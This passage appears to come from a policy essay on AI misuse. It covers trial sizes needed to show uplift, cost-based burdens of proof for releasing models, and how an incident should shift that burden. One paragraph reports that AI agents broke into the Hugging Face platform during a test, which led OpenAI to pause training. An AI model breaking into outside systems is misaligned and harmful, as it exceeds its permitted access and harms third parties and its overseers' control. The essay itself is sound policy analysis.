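where p is the success rate without the model and ln is the natural logarithm. With Active Site's 6.6%, ruling out a doubling would take about 460 people per group, six times as many as that trial had, and ruling out a 50% increase would take about 1,350. A rule that no developer can release a model without such proof would in practice ban most releases until someone paid for much larger trials.

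It makes more sense to let the burden of proof depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would double the harm from a type of attack that now costs victims $1 billion a year. Releasing it would add an expected $100 million of harm a year. If holding it back for a year would cost legitimate users $30 million, the developer should wait, even though the model is probably harmless. If the attacks cost only $100 million a year, the expected extra harm would be $10 million, and the developer should release it. These figures are invented, and the 10% would be the hardest to estimate. But arguing about that probability would be more productive than arguing about whether a trial's result was statistically significant.

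The case for making developers prove safety is strongest when the potential harm is extreme and the release cannot be undone, as with an open-weight model.

### Whether an incident should shift the burden

How much one incident should change our estimate of uplift depends on how many attempts there were, even though people may feel after an attack that the developer should have to prove its model made no difference. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has no effect on a 1% success rate or doubles it to 2%. If attackers made 50 attempts with the model, the chance of at least one success is 39% with no effect and 64% with a doubling. Learning that at least one attempt succeeded would raise the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 62%. But if there were 1,000 attempts, at least one success would be almost certain either way, so we would learn almost nothing about uplift from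 that fact alone.

An incident can be much stronger evidence against a specific claim. If a developer has said its safeguards prevent its model from helping with a certain attack, one failure shows that the claim was too broad. The developer should then have to show it has fixed the problem before relying on those safeguards again.

OpenAI did something like this in 2026, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and demanded stronger evidence that models behave as intended. The company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it gathered that evidence. But the agents had attacked Hugging Face themselves, and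 there was no human attacker who might have managed without them. The incident is therefore a better precedent for shifting the burden of proof on safeguards than on uplift.

In misuse cases, the main reason to ask more of the developer is that it may hold the evidence. A provider with API logs could reasonably be required to give them to an independent investigator, along with its own estimate of the model's effect. This requirement would not presume that the model was necessary for the attack. If the provider refused or had deleted the records, the investigator could give less weight to its claim that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. The developer of an open-weight model might have no logs, but it could still provide its test results.
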